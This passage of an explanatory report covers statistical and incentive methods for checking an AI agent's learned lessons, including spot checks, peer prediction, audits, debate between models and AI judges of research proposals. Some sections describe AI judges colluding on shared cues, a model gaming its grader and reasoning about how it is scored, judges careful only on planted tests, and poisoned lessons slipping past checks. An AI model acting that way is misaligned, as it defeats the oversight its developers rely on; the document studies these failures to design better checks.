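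Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, showed that an agent can reliably estimate a set of properties against such an attacker exactly when a learner can master that set from examples that arrive one at a time in the worst possible order. The Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension as the relevant measure. Dogariu and Yu (2023), in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, define it with a tree of questions. Each question is whether an item has the property, and the next item depends on the answer. The dimension is the depth of the largest tree in which every sequence of answers matches some property in the set. With a thousand possible length limits, the VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is 9 because an opponent can keep halving the range of limits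 that fit the answers so far.

An agent's actions can change its future data stream even when nobody is attacking it. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions influence what its users do next, and therefore the data it receives. A self-updating agent creates a similar loop, because the lessons it keeps affect which tasks it succeeds at and which notes it writes afterwards. The larger sample sizes may therefore be appropriate even for an agent that learns only from its own work.

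### A few trusted examples among many untrusted ones

An agent may already have a large collection of untrusted data but be able to verify only a few examples. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls this the semi-verified model. A share α of the data is genuine, the rest could be anything, and the learner also has k verified examples from the same source as the genuine ones.

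If α is one half or less, the untrusted data can support several different conclusions. An operation might take about one second in half of the records and about ten in the other half, with nothing to show which half is fake. A learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. This works because fake data must look different from the genuine data to shift the answer a lot, so it forms a separate cluster.

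The learner then uses the verified examples to pick the right answer from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified examples, so a list of 1,000 needs about three times as many as a list of ten. When the learner is estimating an average, the error is on the order of σ/√α, apart from logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. If only a quarter of the data is genuine, the error is about twice what σ alone would suggest.

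This could save an agent many checks when many lessons concern the same question. If the coding assistant has 200 conflicting notes about how long an operation takes, it could group them and verify a few timings instead of checking all 200. The method fails if the genuine notes don't describe the same thing. Charikar and colleagues point out that untrusted data can't reduce the amount of trusted data a learner needs unless the learner assumes something about the untrusted data.

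### One check that scores many rules

In the bandit problem, a check shows the reward of only one action. A check on a lesson can reveal more if the agent is choosing between rules for judging lessons. If it has ten rules that each label every lesson good or bad, one full check of a lesson shows which of the ten were right about it.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, study this kind of problem. A forecaster hears the advice of N experts in each of n rounds and makes a prediction, but it learns the true answer only if it asks, which it can do at most m times. They derive matching upper and lower limits on how much worse the forecaster must do than the best expert. In the textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, the regret per round has the form

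√(ln N/m).

With ten screens and 100 checks, this gives 0.15, or about 15 more mistakes per 100 lessons than the best screen makes, ignoring constant factors. With 1,000 checks, it gives about five more mistakes per 100 lessons. To compare 1,000 screens instead of ten with the same accuracy, the agent would need only three times as many checks. In a bandit problem, a hundred times as many actions would require about a hundred times as many checks.

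An earlier version of the work, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), shows that average regret can shrink to zero even when the learner asks questions in a smaller and smaller share of rounds, falling towards zero. Over n rounds, a share on the order of (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n is enough. For a million rounds, that is about 95 questions, ignoring constant factors, although regret shrinks very slowly with so few.

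The forecaster needs fewer answers when one expert is clearly best. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a method that, in this case, uses roughly √n answers over n rounds, or about 1,000 in a million. The method uses more when the experts are hard to tell apart, so it keeps the worst-case guarantee.

These forecasters see the answer only after they have predicted, whereas an agent can check a lesson before it decides whether to admit it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) covers this case, in which a question reveals the best choice for the current round in advance. With k questions in T rounds, the regret is at most

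2 × min(T√(2 ln N/k), T² ln N/k²).

The coding assistant makes about 5,200 checks on 52,000 lessons a year. With ten screens, the first expression limits it to about 3,100 more mistakes than the best screen, and the second to about 460. At a fixed checking rate, the second limit doesn't grow with the number of lessons, because the mistakes that the checks prevent offset those the agent makes while it learns which screen is best. But the formula measures losses in units of the worst possible mistake, so if that mistake wastes 20 hours, the second limit is about 9,200 hours.

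### How well lessons fit these models

The low numbers of checks depend on the learner having only a few actions, which it reuses often. If the assistant treated each of its 1,000 weekly lessons as a separate action and wanted to detect differences of ten percentage points, K/ε² would be 100,000 checks, or about 19 years of its budget. Many lessons also come up only once or never, so the assistant would have no series of results to average. The bandit results apply much better to recurring choices, such as which debugging tool, screen or retrieval method to use.

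The bandit guarantees above also assume that a verified reward is correct. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) examines what happens when a language model does the checking. The model's occasional misjudgments do little harm if they cancel out on average. But if its inferred rewards can be off by up to δ, the regret can grow by up to 2δ in every round. An error of 0.01 could add 20,000 to the regret over a million tasks, far more than the few hundred that UCB loses with honest reports. EDV's unanimous vote may well have larger errors that don't cancel out.

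The attacker in the bandit problem also has less power than someone who writes poisoned lessons. False reports change what the assistant believes about tool A, but tool A still fixes 90% of bugs, so the assistant can safely stop checking once it has found the best tool. But a poisoned lesson does harm when the agent uses it, and a source that supplied 1,000 good lessons can supply a bad one next. If someone tampered with tool A after the assistant had stopped checking, the assistant would keep using it indefinitely, because it discards every report that could reveal the change.

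## Can spot checks keep the checkers honest?

The bandit guarantees assume that a verified result is right, but whether it is right depends on who verified it. The coding assistant can get 100 full checks a week. An expert will do few of them, and other models, paid raters or users will do most. Any of these checkers may guess. An expert who has one spare hour a week and needs ten minutes to repeat a check can recheck six of the 100.

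AI researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a dropped phone. The robot could check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask all day. The paper suggested studying agents that see their true reward in only a small share of episodes and have to use signals that are easier to get in the rest. In that example, people's time was scarce. By 2026, models also write programs, proofs and research plans that experts find hard to judge at all, so much of the research is now about models that judge other models' work.

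### When does careful work pay?

Suppose a grader saves effort e by guessing. An expert rechecks each answer with probability f, and the grader pays a fine x if the two disagree. If a guess is wrong with probability w and careful work is never wrong, the grader does better to work when

fwx > e.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes, so e is ten minutes' pay, and the spot-check rate is 10%. If half the lessons are bad, a guess is wrong half the time and the fine has to exceed 200 minutes' pay. If only one lesson in ten is bad, a grader who always answers "good" is wrong 10% of the time, and the fine has to exceed 1,000 minutes' pay, or almost 17 hours' pay. If one lesson in 100 is bad, the fine has to exceed about four weeks' pay. Spot checks therefore motivate graders least when bad lessons are rare, which is probably the usual case.

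The agent can avoid this problem by planting lessons whose quality it already knows. If it mixes ten known bad lessons and ten known good ones into the week's 100, a grader who gives the same answer every time will be wrong on ten of the 120. A fine of just over 120 minutes' pay is then enough, even without any expert rechecks. This works only if the grader can't recognise the planted lessons.

Careful graders make mistakes too, and so do experts. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, give the lowest spot-check rate that works when there are two possible grades and a grader earns R for matching the expert:

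f = (e/R)/(P_bb − P_ab).

Here P_bb is the chance that a careful grader and the expert both call a lesson bad, and P_ab is the chance that the grader calls it good and the expert calls it bad. If one lesson in ten is bad and each of them judges 90% of lessons correctly, the two chances are equal. A careful grader then agrees with the expert 82% of the time, the same as a grader who always answers "good". Under this rule, no spot-check rate can make careful work more rewarding than always answering "good".

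A different scoring rule can keep graders honest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, subtract a point when the grader's answer on one lesson matches the expert's answer on another. A grader who always answers "good" then scores zero on average, while the careful grader in this example scores about 0.115 points per spot check.

### Paying graders to agree with each other

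Peer prediction schemes pay graders partly for agreeing with each other, which is meant to save scarce expert time. Economists have designed many of these schemes so that each grader does best to work honestly if everyone else does. Gao and colleagues show that they can require more expert checks than paying a flat rate for every answer the expert doesn't recheck.

But graders can also agree without doing the work. In peer grading, students mark each other's essays, and they can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. If they all mark by length, their marks will agree even if nobody reads the essays.

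Suppose half the lessons are bad, careful graders are right 90% of the time, and the expert is always right. Half the lessons are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Graders earn 60 minutes' wages for matching the expert on a spot-checked lesson, and careful work takes ten minutes. On average, a careful grader earns 54 minutes' wages per spot check, while one who judges by length earns 30. If unchecked lessons earn flat pay, the 24-minute difference makes careful work worthwhile for the grader once the spot-check rate reaches 10/24, or about 42%.

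If graders earn 20 minutes' wages for matching another grader instead of flat pay, those who go by length always match each other, while careful graders match each other 82% of the time. The spot-check rate then has to reach 49% for graders to be better off all working carefully than all going by length. Even at that rate, a single grader who starts working carefully while the others go by length loses money, because they match the others less often. The rate has to reach 59% before a grader gains by switching alone.

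Gao and colleagues prove that flat pay needs no more spot checks than any scheme of this type they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how accurate graders are. Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because careful work is best for each grader whatever the others do. Their proof assumes that graders care only about average pay, use one approach for all their work, and share some cue that takes no effort to see. It also treats rewards as free, which is reasonable for course marks but not for wages.

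One reply is to compare graders with graders above them instead of with their equals. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, an expert checks only the top layer of graders, and each lower layer earns money for agreeing with the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to work, honest grading is the only stable outcome. The scheme requires graders to know which layer they are in, a case that the proof by Gao and colleagues doesn't cover. In experiments on ordinary peer prediction, participants answered honestly in some and colluded in at least one.

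AI judges could fall into the same arrangement without intending to collude. If training rewards several models for agreeing, they can easily earn the reward by relying on a shared cue such as length. A vote like the one in EDV is safer as a filter on lessons than as the only training signal for the reviewers who cast it.

### Letting the answer decide what to recheck

Zarkoob and colleagues show that an expert can do less work if the spot-check rate depends on what the grader reported. Suppose one lesson in ten is bad, each lesson has one grader, and neither graders nor experts err. A grader earns 200 minutes' pay, but only when a spot check finds that its answer matches the expert's. If all answers are checked at the same rate, the formula above gives a rate of 50%.

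The expert could instead recheck 50% of "bad" answers and 5.6% of "good" ones. A grader who always says "good" is rarely rechecked and so rarely has a chance to earn, while one who always says "bad" is rechecked often but is usually wrong. Either way, the grader earns ten minutes' pay per lesson on average. A careful grader earns 20 minutes' pay but puts in ten minutes of work, which leaves the same net gain, so rechecking slightly more often than this makes careful work the best choice. With these rates, the expert rechecks 10% of lessons instead of 50%.

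When several people grade the same lesson, the best scheme bases each grader's chance of being checked on that grader's own answer. It sometimes leaves a grader unscored even though the expert has already judged the lesson. The results assume that there are only two possible grades and that the designer knows how common each grade is and how accurate the graders are.

The recheck rates that best motivate graders differ from those that best protect the agent. In the running example, wrongly rejecting a lesson loses an hour and wrongly approving one wastes 20, yet this scheme rechecks only 5.6% of approvals. A grader working with an attacker would face little risk in approving a poisoned lesson. The agent still needs a separate minimum recheck rate for approvals, based on the harm they could do.

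### What happened when every road got an audit

All of this assumes that people respond to the spot-check rate. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this assumption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told some of them, chosen at random, that government auditors were certain to inspect their project. The others kept the usual chance of an audit, about 4%. He told the villages after they had won funding but before construction began.

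To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Olken's team also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the likely cost of each road with what the village reported spending. The share of reported spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit chance and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The estimated effect is about eight percentage points in most versions of the analysis, but in one it falls to 4.8 points and could be due to chance.

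The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction by the auditors, because villages they had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. According to an earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the savings were more than large enough to justify the audits.

Still, multiplying the audit rate by 25 reduced the missing money by less than a third. In the condition above, f had reached its maximum, so the weak point must have been the expected penalty. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken estimates that expecting an audit cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced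 re-election within two years.

Officials also shifted to practices the auditors didn't check, giving more of the jobs to relatives of those running the project. Even in villages without the extra audits, they overstated quantities rather than prices, which are easier to verify. A grader who knows that the expert compares only final answers could similarly get the answer right and make up the explanation, which matters if the agent also stores the explanation.

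Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and found little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed his data and found that these invitations cut missing spending by eight to ten percentage points in villages without the extra audits, and by almost nothing in villages with them. Villagers who expected an audit attended less and raised fewer problems. These findings come from splitting an existing experiment into smaller groups, so they are less certain than the main result. If the pattern holds more widely, users who now report an assistant's bad lessons may stop once they know that an expert audits those lessons.

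### Training a model instead of fining it

A fine works on people because they expect it and would rather keep the money. A deployed model acting as a judge has no wages to lose, and its weights don't change when an expert finds a mistake. A developer can write in the prompt that an expert will audit the answers, but would have to test whether this improves them. Spot checks of a deployed model mainly measure how reliable it is, so the agent can decide whether to keep using it.

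During training, a reward affects a model more like a fine affects people. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scored well more likely, whether or not the model anticipates the score. Effort counts against careful work only if the training penalises it, for example by deducting points for every token. The deduction then takes the place of e, and a model can learn to guess if the reward for being right is too small to offset it.

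A heavier fine can't replace checks in training as it can with people, because what a model learns depends on how many checks take place. In theory, a person who cares only about average pay responds the same way to a 1% chance of a 100-dollar fine as to a certain one-dollar fine. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training judgments, spot-checks 1% of them and multiplies those rewards by 100. On average, the model's weights get the same update as if an expert had checked all 10,000, but that update is based on 100 results and is about ten times as noisy.

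Whether spot checks work also depends on what they reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or rewarded. If planted test lessons look different from real ones, training can teach a judge to be careful only with the planted ones. A developer should therefore draw at least some spot checks from the judge's ordinary work.

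### Letting models choose what the expert reads

An expert can check just the step that two models disagree about instead of rechecking whole judgments. Suppose an argument for a lesson has 1,000 steps and one is false. An expert who reads ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. If a second model reads the whole argument and identifies the false step, the expert has to read only that step.

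*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes this idea. One model writes out its reasoning and another challenges a step. In the simplest version, settling the dispute takes a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more, whereas earlier theory on debate had assumed an honest debater with unrealistic computing power.

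The method depends on a critic that can find the flaw and has a reason to report it. Two copies of one model may miss the same error. A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into parts so that the flaw is too hard for the critic to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this by having one model break a claim into parts and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. The honest side can then win with about as much computing as its opponent, if the result doesn't depend on tiny errors in those estimates. Many of the coding assistant's lessons, such as "this library is slow under load", come from a measurement, not a long argument, so a debate would add little to a replay.

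A judge can also decline to decide cases it is unsure about. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets a confidence threshold using examples that people have labelled. A small model answers when its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a stronger model. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while answering almost 80% of the cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, which an attacker can prevent.

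At those rates, the assistant's judges would leave about 20 of 100 checks for the expert, who has time for six. An expert who saw only the doubtful cases would also miss the judges' confident mistakes. If the expert used two of the six checks on random cases from the other 80, and the judges were wrong on a fifth of those 80, the chance of finding at least one mistake would be 36% in the first week and 83% within four weeks.

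### Many weak labels or a few strong ones

Experts can also use their time to produce labels for training a judge. If each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the lesson, the judge needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would with correct ones. That is about three times as many when labels are 80% accurate and 25 times as many when they are 60% accurate.

Suppose an expert's label costs $20 and is always right, while a model's costs 50 cents. A budget of $1,000 buys 50 expert labels or 2,000 from the model. If the model is 80% accurate, its 2,000 labels are worth about 720 correct ones, and if it is 60% accurate, about 80. At these prices, the model's labels are the better buy even at 60% accuracy, but only if its errors are random. If the model rates long lessons too highly, a judge trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and more labels won't help.

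*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this choice by training language models on yes-or-no questions with a fixed labelling budget. Depending on the budget, the best results came from many weak labels, a few strong ones, or a mix of both. A mix could reach higher accuracy at lower cost than either kind alone. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same budget, because the models had already learned something about the tasks.

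Plentiful labels can also come from decisions people made for other reasons. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to sort management research pitches into four levels of quality. The models averaged 31% accuracy, compared with 25% for chance. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better. A company might similarly train a judge for a coding assistant on records of which code changes its engineers later reverted, although a judge trained on past decisions will also learn their biases.

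### How far AI judges fall short on research proposals

Whether an AI judge is worth auditing depends on how much better it is than guessing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this for AI safety research proposals, where no test can settle which idea is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

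Even the experts' labels were unreliable at first. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues from outside their pair only 53% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, and the estimated agreement on those is 77%. An agent that treats one expert's quick opinion as the truth could easily penalise a judge for a correct answer.

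The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests doesn't seem to make a model good at this kind of judgment.

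Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

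The human standard is also open to dispute. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The labels record which proposals the researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposed research to see which would have succeeded.

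Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most reasoning it could do. If those figures are right, careful work improves its judgment by 12 percentage points. That is a small difference to base a reward on in the condition for honest work, and a spot check will often score a careless judgment as highly as a careful one. The difference is also hard to measure. An expert would need about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses at random. At six comparisons a week, that would take about seven months. The expert would need fewer than ten to distinguish random guessing from a judge that is right 95% of the time, as one might be when it can run the code.
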